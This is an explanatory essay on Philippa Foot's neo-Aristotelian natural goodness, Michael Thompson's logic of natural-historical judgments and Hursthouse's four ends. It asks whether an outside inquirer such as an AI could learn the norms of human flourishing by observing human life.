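# Natural goodness and whether a non-human inquirer could know what human flourishing requires

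## What is natural goodness, and why ask whether a non-human could know it?

Natural goodness is the central idea of a theory of ethics that the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1920–2010) set out in her 2001 book *Natural Goodness*. On this theory, calling a person just or kind is the same sort of judgment as calling an oak's roots deep and sound. In both cases, we judge a living thing by the way its kind lives. Human beings need justice as oaks need deep roots, and an individual that lacks what its kind needs has something wrong with it. Philosophers call the position neo-Aristotelian naturalism. Like Aristotle, its defenders ground ethics in human nature, and they count moral facts as natural facts, like facts about roots and wings.

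Humans have learned a great deal about oaks and wolves without being either. If moral truths are truths about another living thing, the human being, then perhaps a non-human inquirer could learn them in the same way. The inquirer might be a rational animal from somewhere else or, more realistically, an artificial intelligence, which has no biological life of its own but can draw on an enormous written record of human life.

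### "Good" and the kind of thing judged

The theory rests on a point about grammar. In his 1956 paper *Good and Evil*, the logician Peter Geach compared the phrases "red car" and "good car". If a colour-blind man with sharp eyes sees that a distant object is a car, and his friend sees that it is red, together they can work out that it is a red car. But nobody can learn that something is a good car by finding out separately that it is good and that it is a car. The standard for "good" depends on the noun it describes, as it does for "big", which is why a big flea is not a big animal.

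Some of Geach's contemporaries concluded that "good" mainly expresses approval, because good knives and good stomachs have no describable feature in common. Geach replied by comparing "good" to "square of". We can't square every number by multiplying it by the same amount, since 2 has to be doubled and 3 tripled. Yet "square of" is not ambiguous, and once someone names the number, its square is fixed. In the same way, once it is clear what an A is, what counts as a good A does not depend on anybody's tastes. Geach imagined someone who fully understood cricket but did not care about it, and who could still say what makes a good batting wicket as well as any fan could.

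Geach conceded that the step from "man" to "good man" is much harder, though he thought it possible. In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Elizabeth Anscombe (1958) compared virtues to teeth. The number of teeth that man has is the number for the species, not the average among men. Anscombe suggested that the species might also "have" certain virtues, when considered in terms of thought and choice as well as biology. She also defended the inference from what an organism is like to what it needs. If a plant will not flourish without a certain environment, it needs that environment, whether or not anyone wants the plant to live. In this report, to flourish means to live well as a member of one's kind.

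### Plants and animals

Foot built a theory on these hints. In *Interview with Philippa Foot* (Lewis, 2003), she recalled surprising some people by opening a lecture with the claim that moral philosophy should begin with plants. Her theory starts with the life form, which is what a living thing is, such as an oak, a wolf or a human, understood as the pattern of life by which people describe and judge its parts and activities. She got this idea from Michael Thompson, her graduate student in Los Angeles. He had noticed that sentences such as "the wolf hunts in packs" describe a life form and can stay true even when many individual wolves don't hunt in packs. He called these sentences natural-historical judgments.

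Moving from description to evaluation requires two groups of such sentences. As Voorhoeve (2009) put it to Foot in *The Grammar of Goodness*, one group describes the life cycle of the species, including growth, self-maintenance and reproduction. The other describes how the species does these things, such as how it feeds, defends itself, develops and breeds. Together they yield norms for the individual. Deer escape predators by running, so a slow deer is defective. Hedgehogs do not, so a hedgehog that ran from a predator would be defective, as would a deer that tried to make itself as small as possible.

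Only features that play a part in the life of the species count towards natural goodness. A peacock needs the colours of his tail to get a mate. As far as Foot knew, the blue tit's patch of blue has no such role, so a blue tit without one would be unusual, but nothing would be wrong with it.

The norms concern how the kind lives, so an animal can meet them and still fare badly through bad luck. Foot's example, which Lott (2018) discusses in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, is the swiftest deer in a herd, which runs ahead of the others and falls into the hunter's trap. Its speed is still a good thing in a deer. A defect also doesn't have to hurt the animal that has it. Levy (2009) mentions the honeybee that does not dance and the wolf that lets the others hunt, which are defective even if they lose nothing by it. These two examples matter later in the report because justice often benefits everyone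 except the just person.

Foot contrasts natural goodness with what she calls secondary goodness, which a thing has because it suits someone's purposes. A vacuum cleaner is good if it serves the people who use it. Living things can have secondary goodness too, as when a horse carries its rider just as the rider wishes or a rose grows where the gardener wants it. Natural goodness is "intrinsic or 'autonomous' goodness", as Lott quotes Foot, because it depends only on how the individual stands to its own life form. A wolf without fierceness might suit a zoo very well but would still be a defective wolf. Rivers change with the seasons and look rather like living things, but they cannot be defective in their own right. A dry river is defective only from the point of view of farmers or fish.

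### The human will

Foot holds that this pattern of judgment stays the same when the living thing is human. She told Voorhoeve that an animal that liked alcohol and had a steady supply would probably drink itself to death, whereas people can know what drink does to them and restrain the urge. So they can have, and need, the virtue of temperance. She then asked where in this progression she had moved to a different kind of judgment, and why anyone should treat a human's need for temperance differently from a deer's need for speed.

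Judgments of goodness in humans and in other animals are about different things. Animals go for the good thing they see, while "human beings go for what they see as good" (Foot's book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot*, 2018). People act for reasons, and this capacity, like any other, can be in good or bad order. For Foot, a virtue is an intelligent disposition to take certain things as reasons for action. A child's hunger, for example, is a reason to feed the child. Someone who sees the hunger and finds no reason in it has a defect of the will, which is what Foot means by vice. She thought that people who neglect their own health or future also have a defective will, which is partly why she disliked the word "moral".

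Rosalind Hursthouse, the New Zealand philosopher who wrote *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), developed the approach into a way of assessing character traits by the ends they serve in the life of a social and rational animal. Thompson contributed more to its underlying logic.

### Why humans need promises

Promising is the clearest worked case, and Foot followed Anscombe's reasoning about it. Humans depend heavily on what other people will do in the future, and mostly they can neither force nor supervise those people. A dying mother who asks a friend to bring up her child, for example, needs more than the friend's present affection, which may fade after she is gone. A promise lets her bind the friend's will, and much of what is good in human life depends on people having that power over each other. Being able to rely on promises is therefore what Foot calls an Aristotelian necessity, something a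 kind of creature needs because its good depends on it. Wolves need to hunt together in the same sense, so a wolf that hangs back from the hunt is defective as a wolf. Likewise, a human who treats a promise as nothing once it becomes inconvenient is defective in will.

Breaking a promise can be a defect even if the practice of promising would survive it, just as an idle wolf is defective even if its pack would survive. In *Natural Goodness*, Foot takes an example from the memoirs of the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin. The explorer Miklouho-Maclay had a servant who had agreed to work for him on condition that he never be photographed. One day, while the servant was asleep, Maclay, who was collecting anthropological material, was strongly tempted to photograph him but did not. On Foot's account, taking the picture would have been acting badly even if the servant came to no harm and never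 found out, because people need to be able to rely on one another's word when they cannot check.

She thought one could break a trivial promise for an unexpected chance to do something one had longed to do for years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her saying that it is not always rational to keep a promise or even to tell the truth. But she ruled out torture in all circumstances.

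### More than survival and reproduction

Foot's examples of owls and wolves can make it seem that she is deriving ethics from evolution. Her critics have developed this concern into a dilemma, which Moosavi sets out in *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism*. If the theory relies on Aristotle's view that living things have purposes, it relies on biology that scientists gave up long ago. If it relies on modern biology, the virtues become whatever traits promote survival and reproduction, and some of those traits are morally ugly.

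Foot rejected the second option. She wrote that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, but choosing not to have them need not be, because "human good is not the same as plant or animal good". She told Lewis that someone who lived to a great age and left many descendants but had no happiness would have lived a wretched life. Acting well also sometimes leads to a person's death. Foot discussed more than once a farm boy from the Sudetenland who accepted execution rather than serve in the SS, and she held that any theory that makes his choice look irrational is a bad theory.

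Contentment is not an adequate measure either. Foot asked Voorhoeve to consider Frederick and Rosemary West, who abused and murdered children, and to imagine someone who helped them go on enjoying it. Nobody would say that this person had done them any good. She concluded that the kind of happiness that is the human good means the enjoyment of good things, and that what counts as good here depends on the will being innocent. But she also thought the farm boy and others like him had given up real happiness, and she told Lewis she was "stuck" on how to reconcile that with her claim about the Wests.

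So the theory's standard for human beings already has moral content. Moosavi accepts this but argues that it doesn't damage the theory, because moral facts can be natural facts, as much a part of the world as facts about oaks, even though no science discovers them by its own methods. Whether or not that reply succeeds, the moral content means that no inquirer, human or not, can work out Foot's human good from tables of life expectancy and birth rates.

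### Stating, applying and being moved

An outside observer here is an inquirer who studies human life without living it, whereas a participant lives a human life and is answerable to its norms. Asking whether an outside observer could "know" what human flourishing requires conflates several achievements that may not occur together.

One part of knowing what human flourishing requires is stating the norms correctly, for example, that humans need to be able to rely on promises, that cruelty to children is a vice everywhere, and that a trivial promise may sometimes be overridden. A machine could do some of this by repeating what people have written. It is harder to tell a true norm from a mistake that a whole community makes. Doing so requires some understanding of why the norm holds.

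Applying the norms to new cases takes more than knowing them. Anscombe's example is the late payment of a debt. She wrote that whether a particular debtor's delay is unjust can only be settled "according to what's reasonable", and that there can be no canon for this beyond a few examples. She meant this as a point of principle, so further philosophical work would not supply one. An inquirer might therefore know every general truth about justice and still misjudge a particular debtor, as people often do.

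A person can also be moved by a promise, which means taking it as a reason and acting on it. Maclay could have known that he had promised, and that photographing the man asleep would break the promise, and still have taken the photograph. Foot changed her mind about how being moved is connected to this kind of knowledge. In a 1972 paper she compared morality with etiquette. She argued that someone can know the rules of both and have no reason to follow them, so a man who rejects morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". By the time of *Natural Goodness* she thought that he does have a reason, and that failing to act on it is a defect in his practical reasoning.

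Foot's later answer was meant for humans, and it may not apply to anyone else. On her account, the standards of practical reasoning depend on the species. An AI that recognised a promise but felt no pull to keep it would not be a defective human being, because it is not a human being. It has no life form whose standards it could fail to meet, so on the theory's own terms it seems to be like a vacuum cleaner, which people can call good or bad for their purposes. Foot set artefacts aside, saying only that they resemble living things in some ways and non-living things in others. Anscombe had already noticed that a plant's needs affect what a person does only if the person wants the plant to flourish, whereas nobody can be wholly indifferent to everything they think they need. An AI might likewise care little whether humans flourish, and then human needs would have little effect on what it does.

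### A first reason on each side

One reason to think an AI could at least state the norms of human flourishing is that natural goodness does not depend on who is judging it. Foot insisted to Julian Baggini in *The Natural* that moral judgment has nothing to do with what the speaker feels or wants, and that a hedgehog that fled would be objectively defective. People who cannot see in the dark know that an owl should. Geach's man who cares nothing for cricket can still describe a good wicket. Anyone who looks can also learn many of the facts Foot relies on about human beings. Children are born helpless and have to learn to speak, the old grow infirm, and people do badly when they are very lonely. If we can know what an owl needs without being owls, anyone who denies that a non-human could know what humans need has to explain the difference.

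In *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, Thompson argues that there could be rational species that reason only about how to get what they want, or only about their own advantage. For them, justice would be no part of reasoning well. It is part of sound human reasoning, but Thompson thinks nobody learns this by watching humans closely. The knowledge has to be given "from inside", because the way humans reason helps make it true. Humans generally take the fact that they promised as a reason, and their doing so is part of what makes their life form the kind it is, and therefore part of why promises give them reasons. Moosavi adds that humans think of their life form in the first person, as the one they themselves bear, and that observation cannot supply this way of thinking. An AI cannot truthfully think of human life in this way.

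That is a serious difficulty, but a non-human may still be able to gain this knowledge. Thompson describes how humans come by it, and people can tell others many things that those others could not have found out for themselves. And if promises bind humans partly because humans take them seriously, then an outside observer can see some of what makes them binding in what people do and say. But observation may not settle which patterns of behavior count, since humans both keep and break promises and have given reasons for both.

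## How does a statement about a life form differ from a statistic?

On Foot's theory, a survey of how often people keep their promises would not settle whether keeping promises is part of how humans live. Her standard for human beings comes from natural-historical judgments, and these do not report how common anything is. Michael Thompson argued for this in *The Representation of Life*, an essay first published in 1995 and later revised. Its examples are mostly plants and animals, and very little of it concerns morality.

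He asks readers to imagine the voice-over in a nature documentary. The narrator says that the female bobcat gives birth to two to four cubs in spring, while the screen shows one mother with three. If those cubs die of distemper, the film-maker can shoot the summer scenes with another family without deceiving anyone, because the film is about the bobcat and not about those particular animals. The same switch in a biography would be fraudulent. The tense is also unusual, because "the bobcat gives birth in spring" is just as true in November as in April.

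Wording alone does not show whether a sentence expresses a natural-historical judgment. "The domestic cat has four legs" normally does, but someone who says in alarm that "the domestic cat has three legs" is probably talking about the family pet. Thompson calls the standard form, "the S is F" or "S's are F", an Aristotelian categorical, and he calls the whole set of true natural-historical judgments about one life form its natural history.

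### All, some or most

"The S is F" doesn't mean that all S's are F or that some are, though it is natural to read it as a loose claim about all, some or most of them. "Man sheds his teeth" can't mean that every human being sheds every milk tooth, because some people keep a few. "Some" is too weak, since some cats have three legs and that does not make it true that the cat has three legs.

A statement about a life form can be true even if it doesn't describe most of its members. Thompson's example is that the mayfly breeds shortly before dying, although most mayflies die long before they can breed. He concludes that such a statement, which he calls a natural-historical judgment, can be true even if the individuals that fit it are "as rare as one likes, statistically speaking". Lott imagines a disease that destroys the legs of Asian elephants, so that no living one has four. It would still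 be true that the Asian elephant has four legs, which is why we would think of these elephants as having lost something.

### Why traits add up differently

Thompson also points to a difference in what follows from these judgments. If the S is F, and the S is G, then the S is both F and G. Biologists routinely rely on this rule when they build up long descriptions of an organism, one feature after another, without asking how many individuals have all the features listed.

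Statistical claims can't be combined like this. Suppose that each of 20 traits occurs in 90% of the members of a species, and that the traits are independent. Then only about 12% of members (0.9²⁰) have all 20. With 100 such traits, about 3 in 100,000 (0.9¹⁰⁰) have them all. Most members have any given trait, but fewer than half have any given seven, since 0.9⁷ is about 48%. The problem also arises when traits aren't independent. If 60% of a species have one trait and 60% have another, as few as 20% may have both.

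Thompson applies his rule repeatedly and arrives at a description that is true of the life form but fits no individual that has ever lived. He cheerfully accepts this, remarking that "nobody's perfect".

The rule has trouble with sex differences, though. Leslie (2007) discusses "ducks lay eggs" and "lions have manes" as problems for one theory of generics, which are general sentences without a quantifier such as "all" or "most". On that theory, a generic is true if each member of the kind would have the property in the circumstances most normal for it. But male ducks don't lay eggs even in those circumstances. Thompson's rule seems to face a similar problem, because lions have manes and lions suckle their cubs, but a maned lion that suckled cubs would hardly be the perfect lion that real lions fall short of.

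Thompson could reply that such sentences are abbreviations. His own narrator talks about the female bobcat, and he allows natural-historical judgments to mention stages of life such as infancy. "The male lion has a mane" and "the female lion suckles her cubs" can then be joined. This seems a good reply, but it makes the rule less useful as a test, because we have to know something about how lions reproduce before we can tell which sentences the rule allows us to join.

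### "Other things being equal"

Explaining "the bobcat breeds in spring" as "every bobcat breeds in spring, other things being equal" relies on the natural history that the added phrase was meant to replace. Philosophers often treat scientific generalisations this way. The phrase could mean that nothing interferes, but we need natural history to know what counts as interference. Bobcat cubs grow if their mother nurses them and die if she leaves them alone. In physics, her milk is as much an outside influence on a cub as anything else that happens to it. We think of her absence as the disruption only because we already know that bobcats nurse their young for several weeks. Caterpillars feed themselves from the start, so a mother's absence disrupts nothing for them.

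The phrase might instead refer to normal conditions. "Water is a liquid" presupposes conditions such as room temperature, but these are normal for us. Ice and steam are water too, so spelling out the conditions tells us nothing more about water. In Thompson's invented example, bobcats breed only after a hormone is released, which happens only at certain altitudes and in the shade of a certain kind of pine. Spelling out these conditions tells us more about bobcats, including where they live and how their bodies work, so the conditions are part of the bobcat's natural history.

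Millum (2006), in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*, defines normal conditions in a way that does not presuppose the natural history. For him they are the conditions in which a trait developed when natural selection favoured it. "The S is F" then becomes a universal statement:

for every x, if x is an S and x is in normal conditions, then x is F.

This version even obeys the conjunction rule, if we combine the conditions as well as the traits. But with enough traits, there may be no animal that meets all the conditions, and then the combined statement is true only because it applies to nothing. This version also treats a remark about how bobcats live as a claim about their ancestors, which Thompson says it is not. The dispute is partly about whether biological function depends on evolutionary history.

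### "A properly constituted horse"

The German logician Gottlob Frege suggested that "the horse is a four-legged animal" might mean that all properly constituted horses are four-legged animals. Thompson asks what "properly constituted" covers. A vet who passes a horse as sound has checked a limited number of points, and some sound horses will lack some of the many other features in the natural history of the horse. If the phrase means a horse that is as it should be in every respect, there are probably no such horses. In modern logic, any statement about all the members of an empty class is true, so it would also be true that all properly constituted horses have six legs.

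"Every horse ought to have four legs" is still a statement about the horse as a life form, once we specify which "ought" is meant. "Ought" can express what people want, as when they say that every cockroach ought to die. To exclude that sense, we have to say that a horse ought to have four legs considering that it is a horse. Since this is the same for every horse, the word "every" adds nothing to the statement.

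Thompson thinks that norms come from natural-historical judgments. He denies that these judgments are disguised norms, because the sentences in a field guide are plainly factual.

### From description to defect

A natural history is more than a list of features, because the features depend on one another. Thompson expresses this dependence with the phrase "in order that". For example, a plant has blossoms of a certain type in order that insects will come and spread its pollen. If this sentence is true, then the plant has such blossoms and insects do come and spread its pollen, and each of these claims is itself a natural-historical judgment. By contrast, a statement about what a person intends can be true even if the intended result doesn't happen. A student who owes a professor a paper may step behind a pillar in order to avoid her, and this remains true of him even if she sees him.

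Suppose students dissecting a live frog ask why its heart keeps contracting. If "to circulate the blood" satisfies them, they would expect the same answer about the next frog, because they are asking about frogs as a kind. If they asked why someone was hiding behind a pillar, they would not expect the same answer about a person hiding behind another pillar.

"In order that" does not refer to a designer's purpose either. Thompson imagines that God created some animal so that there would be plenty of pink fur along the banks of the Monongahela River. Even then, pleasing God would not be the fur's function in the animal's life.

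Thompson then gives a simple rule for moving from description to evaluation. If the S is F and this S is not F, then this S is defective in that it is not F. The cat has four legs and Tibbles has three, so Tibbles is defective in lacking a leg. Both premises are statements of fact. Thompson contrasts this with a rule for oddness, under which an individual is odd if it lacks what most of its kind have. He says the majority has little to do with the individual.

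On its own, the rule for defects would count too many things as defects, including a blue tit's missing patch, so Foot restricted it to features that play a part in the life of the species. Hearts make a "lub-dub" sound, but, as Millum points out, a silent heart that pumped properly would not be defective. He takes Foot's restriction to allow only features that can appear in true "in order that" judgments. If ornithologists found that blue tits choose their mates by the patch, Foot would have to change her verdict and count a missing patch as a defect.

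### A separate logical form?

Thompson claims that "the S is F" is a distinct logical form, just as "all S's are F" is. A sceptic might say that it is only one use of generics. Thompson replies that generics are a "rag-bag" of different kinds of statement, and linguistic evidence gives him some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* explains that English has no grammatical form used only for generics, and that generics themselves differ. "Tigers are striped" seems to generalise over individual tigers, whereas "dodos are extinct" describes the kind, since no single dodo can be extinct.

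But generics about many kinds of things are hard to reduce to frequencies. Cohen (2022), in *Genericity*, describes one broad approach on which "birds fly" means that enough birds fly. The difficulty is saying how many is enough. Over 80% of books are paperbacks, yet "books are paperbacks" sounds wrong. Leslie suggests that people accept a generic even at low frequencies if the property is characteristic of the kind ("ducks lay eggs") or strikingly dangerous ("ticks carry Lyme disease"). Psychologists have since tested such judgments in experiments.

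Scientists use generics too, and not only about organisms. *Generic Generalizations in Science* argues that many supposed "other things being equal" laws are really generics. Lemeire's *Why Use Generic Language in Science?* gives examples such as "Americans overestimate social class mobility" and "sound waves carry gravitational mass".

So the failure of "all", "some" and "most" does not show that statements about life forms have a logic of their own. Better evidence is that people can infer from such a statement that an individual which doesn't fit it is defective. Other generalizations don't support this inference. "Ticks carry Lyme disease" does not imply that a tick without the disease is defective, nor does "Americans misjudge social mobility" imply that an American who estimates it correctly is.

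Thompson foresaw the objection that he had identified a subject matter rather than a logical form. He pointed to the role of "in order that", but noticed that the phrase also occurs in descriptions of machines and techniques. A carburettor is there to mix air and fuel, and a lye bath to harden leather. The difference, he thinks, is that a technique exists only if someone has thought of it, while redwoods made glucose long before anyone knew how. He also admits that other types of general statement might share the features he lists. His case for a separate logical form is therefore incomplete, but Foot doesn't need it. She needs judgments about a life form to be true or false regardless of what most of its members do or what anyone wants, and to support verdicts of defect.

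### What makes the judgments true

Frequency does not make a natural-historical judgment true, but Thompson still connects these judgments to individuals. He has no doubt that many of the features in a natural history must also belong to many of the individuals, and he says that denying this would be a bold sort of Platonism. But this requirement applies to the natural history as a whole and does not determine how many individuals must fit any particular judgment in it.

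Someone could insist that the wolf has wings and that every wolf so far has been defective. Counting wingless wolves would not refute this person, who could dismiss each one as defective. But wings have no connection with anything else that wolves have or do. Wolves hunt and raise their young on the ground, and flight would explain nothing about their bodies or behaviour. By contrast, few mayflies survive to breed, but without breeding there would be no mayflies, and we can follow the stages that lead up to it in those few. This suggests that a natural-historical judgment is true because of a feature's place in a way of life that some individuals actually live. Thompson says only that such judgments express an understanding of the life form, and that this understanding can be "mostly true or largely mistaken".

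Millum complains that neither Foot nor Thompson seriously explains how anyone could learn these truths. He asks whether a stag's antlers are for defence against predators, for fighting other males, or for both. Each answer fits the rest of the stag's life well enough, and Millum thinks we need evolutionary history to decide. He is right that this fit is not enough, but observers can often narrow down the answers by looking further. In most deer species, females face the same predators without antlers, which is evidence against defence as the main function.

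The human case is harder because people disagree about the whole way of life that human features are supposed to fit into. Defenders of the virtues may say that humans are by nature just and that the violence in human history is a record of defects, but they need a better reason for this claim than the person in the winged-wolf example has for theirs.

### Beyond counting

An observer needs some idea of the life form even to know what to count. Thompson imagines a new kind of shark that lives on plankton, which it filters from the water through structures on its sides. Sometimes it also chases, chews and swallows smaller fish, but none of their flesh reaches its bloodstream. The flesh turns into a foul brew, which the shark spews out to frighten predators. The chase looks exactly like feeding, so an observer could count every catch accurately and still be wrong to record it as a meal.

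Looking more closely at the individual is not always enough to correct such a mistake. When an amoeba's cell divides, the amoeba is reproducing, whereas the same process in a human being is usually part of growth or self-maintenance. The difference is in how amoebas and humans live, which no one can see in the dividing cell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Foot has a similar example, in which a botanist has to distinguish a fern's own growth from growth caused by blight, and measuring the growth is not enough to do this.

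To understand the shark, an observer has to find out where the flesh goes, what the plankton does for the shark and how predators react, and then redescribe the chase. This is still observation, and it doesn't require being a shark. But it involves repeatedly comparing particular events with an idea of the whole life, and revising either when they don't fit.

Someone who wanted to count broken promises would first have to tell promises from predictions and polite remarks, which requires knowing what people use promises for. Even with an accurate count, they would have to work out whether breaking a promise is part of how humans live, as nursing cubs is part of how bobcats live, or a failure in it, as when a mother bobcat leaves her cubs to die.

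## Could a naturalist from outside work out what is good for humans?

A field naturalist can work out that a wolf which hangs back from the hunt is defective, without knowing what it is like to be a wolf. Suppose she follows one pack for several years. At first she sees only wolves running after bison, which could be hunting, play or something else. She infers that they are hunting because they eat what they kill and go hungry when they kill nothing. She then notices that a lone wolf rarely brings down a bison, and that the adults carry meat back to pups too young to hunt. She concludes that wolves hunt in packs to kill prey too big for one wolf.

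She now has a standard for individual wolves. If one of them regularly trails behind and then eats with the others, it lacks something that wolves need. But she has to rule out other explanations first. If the wolf is lame, the defect is in its leg. If it stays behind to guard the pups, it may have no defect, because guarding pups is also part of how wolves live. Levy makes a similar point about honeybees in *Philippa Foot's Theory of Natural Goodness* (2009). Workers defend the hive by stinging, but drones have no stings, so a drone that flees from an intruder is not defective.

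Naturalists can make progress on much harder questions in this way. The philosopher Tim Lewens imagines two naturalists disagreeing about whether killing newborns is characteristic of the chimpanzee, and he doubts that facts about particular chimpanzees would settle it. In 1999 the primatologists Arcadi and Wrangham found these killings hard to explain. The killers were sometimes male and sometimes female, and they did not always eat the infant. Lowe and colleagues (2020) then tested four explanations against 24 years of records from a single population in Uganda's Budongo Forest. If the chimpanzees were killing for meat, for example, they should have eaten the whole body and killed male and female infants equally often. The records best supported the explanation that males kill infants to mate sooner with the mothers, who do not ovulate while nursing.

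### Watching humans

An outside observer could study promising by the same steps. It would see a farmer take money for unripe grain and a mother leave her child with a neighbour. It would see how much of human life depends on such arrangements, and what happens to people nobody trusts. It could then form the judgment Foot needs, that humans keep their promises so that others can rely on them, and assess individuals by it.

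In one respect this observer has an easier job than a naturalist studying wolves, because humans explain what they do and have left letters, court records and many arguments about how to live. Schwartz (2017) argues that Foot's theory cannot provide a useful framework for moral disputes, because humans cannot construct a reasonably comprehensive account of human nature. If the difficulty is that human life is too large for any one person to survey, an inquirer that could take in far more of it might do better.

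Eckert (2025) takes from Anscombe the lesson that people don't need sociology to understand what it means to keep a promise. This is true of anyone who grew up making promises. An outsider would probably need something like sociology. But people often learn slowly, from evidence, what others have known since childhood, and can end up knowing the same thing.

### Hursthouse's four ends

Promise-keeping is only one trait, and an observer would need a way to assess a whole character. Rosalind Hursthouse offers a scheme for this in *On Virtue Ethics*. She begins with plants and adds to the scheme as living things become more complex.

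We evaluate a plant's parts and its operations, such as taking up water, by asking whether they serve two ends, the plant's survival and the continuance of its species. Animals also act, and the more sophisticated ones have emotions and desires, so we evaluate four aspects of these animals. Since they can enjoy things and suffer, they have a third end, which is freedom from pain and the pleasure characteristic of their kind. Social animals such as wolves have a fourth, the good functioning of the group. Settegast's *Good Reasons and Natural Ends* explains that, on Hursthouse's view, a group functions well when living in it helps its members achieve the other three ends.

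A naturalist assessing a wolf would therefore look at its teeth, digestion, hunting and fears, and ask how well they serve all four ends together. A wolf that feared every bison might live longer, but a pack of such wolves would starve.

Human beings have a fifth aspect, because they can act for reasons and not just from inclination. Hursthouse does not add a fifth end, such as contemplation or preparing the soul for an afterlife. She also leaves out bodily health when judging whether someone is a good human being, so being short-sighted does not make anyone a worse one. She evaluates what people do, feel and want, and counts a character trait as a virtue if it serves the four ends in the way characteristic of human beings. Courage, for instance, enables people to protect themselves, their children and their neighbours.

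An outside observer could work out much of what is good for humans. According to Settegast, Hursthouse gives several reasons for thinking honesty good: lies destroy trust, which real friendship requires; liars usually get found out; and honest people don't have to keep watching what they say. An immoralist might reply that most people are easy to fool, and that true friendship is a myth because everyone is out for themselves. An observer with good records could find out how often liars get caught, and whether people help their friends when it is hard on them and nobody is looking.

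Hursthouse would not accept that this settles the matter. She denies that "observation or statistical analysis" could establish our beliefs about how human life goes, because people can always decide, for reasons, to live differently. Her denial seems too strong when applied to whether liars get caught, but more plausible when applied to friendship. Two people might help each other for forty years, and the immoralist could still call it a long exchange of favours. To answer him, an observer would have to say what makes a friendship true, which depends partly on what is worth having in a friend.

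### Genes and elephant seals

Many critics think a naturalist who reasons this way is doing outdated biology. William FitzPatrick's example is the male elephant seal, which fights other males for exclusive control of females and sometimes dies of its injuries. As Moosavi explains in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, FitzPatrick thinks a trait's function is the non-accidental part it plays in copying the animal's genes. Fighting does this effectively even though it is bad for many of the seals, so he concludes that functions need not serve an animal's good. Jay Odenbaugh also explains functions by evolutionary history and calls this "the only good theory we have" of them.

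An observer who took human functions from evolutionary biology might have to count some ugly traits as virtues. Critics have suggested several candidates. Elijah Millgram cites research suggesting that people's desire to dominate others is too strong to allow any kind of justice, and that natural selection has adapted men to commit rape in some circumstances. Chrisoula Andreou points out that sociobiologists have found plausible functions for mothers' killing infants of one sex, just as they have for maternal love. Scott Woodcock argues that the most effective way for groups of altruists to keep out free riders involves prejudice against outsiders.

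Other scholars dispute some of this research, but Moosavi does not think Foot's defenders should rely on that dispute. Our belief in justice never depended on such studies, and it would be odd to give it up because a better study confirmed their findings.

Foot's defenders, such as John Hacker-Wright, reply with Thompson's point that a description of how an animal lives is not a claim about its ancestors. The history of science supports them, since William Harvey worked out that the heart pumps blood more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory.

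FitzPatrick objects that without evolutionary history we can't distinguish a function from a lucky benefit. Micah Lott answers him in *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?* by pointing to the animal's characteristic life cycle. Suppose a lame deer falls behind the herd and so misses the hunter's trap. Its lameness has helped it, but lameness plays no part in how deer escape from predators, and we can know this without knowing how deer evolved. Moosavi adds that it is not even obvious that fighting stops male elephant seals from flourishing in Foot's sense, since fighting is part of how they live.

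Lott admits that this account is circular. A part has a function if it helps the animal to flourish, but we describe what flourishing is for that animal by saying what its parts and activities are for. Moosavi thinks that the circle is harmless only if biologists need the idea of a flourishing organism, and that Foot's defenders have to look at biology to show this need. She recommends recent work on what an organism is. One group of theories, known as organizational accounts, comes close to Foot's idea. On these accounts, the heart has the function of pumping blood because this helps to keep the animal alive, and the living animal in turn maintains its heart. An observer could discover both of these facts by studying living animals.

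So the objection from evolution does not stop an observer from studying wolves and seals as Foot's naturalist does. Ugly traits are still a problem, though, because an ugly trait can be useful to those who have it now. If Lowe and colleagues are right, killing infants helps male chimpanzees reproduce sooner, whatever its history. Hursthouse could say that it damages the group, which is supposed to help its members survive. But the prejudice Woodcock describes would be good for the group if it did protect altruists from free riders.

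Lott's answer is different for humans because, he argues, they characteristically pursue their natural ends by reasoning about what to do. Nobody can therefore understand human natural goodness without understanding what justifies an action. Empirical science does not study this, so it is a matter for the practically wise person, who can see what a situation calls for and act on it. For example, prejudice against outsiders may hold a group together, but it is not a virtue if there is no good reason to treat them badly.

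Lott keeps prejudice off the list of virtues by denying that anyone can draw up the list from behaviour alone. This helps the theory much more than it helps the outside observer. Even if moral norms are natural because they are continuous with the norms for oaks and wolves, as Moosavi argues, an inquirer who only watches humans may be unable to discover them.

### What the four ends leave open

Woodcock has a further objection to the claim that judgments about life forms are independent of evolutionary biology. Defenders such as Hacker-Wright say that these judgments belong to a form of thought that we need to recognise anything as alive. Woodcock replies that a form of thought is too indeterminate for us to work out from it which traits are virtues. We would have to think of both thieves and saints as living things with a life form, and we couldn't judge from this which of them is living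 well.

Hursthouse's four ends are meant to supply some content, but Copp and Sobel (2004), in *Morality and Virtue*, doubt that they are the right standard even for animals. A vet who cared about animals as doctors care about patients might disapprove of alarm calls because they put the caller at risk, whereas Hursthouse would approve of them because they protect the group. A biologist who studies parrots in their original habitat might take those birds as the model for the species, although parrots with the same traits do badly in habitats that other parrots have escaped to. Copp and Sobel also ask why we should judge an animal as a member of its species rather than its herd or its genus. On the genus, Settegast cites John Lemos's reply that a lion is a good mammal only by being a good lion, just as a chair is good furniture only by being a good chair. That seems right, but it doesn't answer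 the vet example, because the vet is already judging the animal as a member of its species.

Copp and Sobel use the snail to challenge the phrase "in the way characteristic of the species". Snails protect themselves by withdrawing into their shells. A snail whose shell was far stronger than the others' but no heavier would have a wonderful shell, even though it wouldn't be characteristic of snails. A snail quick enough to escape a predator wouldn't be defective either. An observer could allow for such cases by asking how well a trait serves the ends, and not only whether it is characteristic. In humans, this would allow for people who are better than any the observer has seen.

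The scheme can allow more than one way of living well. According to the US Department of the Interior, sea otters have no blubber and keep warm with 600,000 to 1,000,000 hairs per square inch. An otter with 900,000 is as sound as one with a million, but an otter with 100,000 would presumably freeze. There may similarly be a range of good ways to be generous or to bring up children, which would explain some of the variation between cultures. Foot also did not think that the virtues settle every moral question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her as holding that part of morality is a system of rights and duties, whose content depends on a code that people could agree to under ideal conditions.

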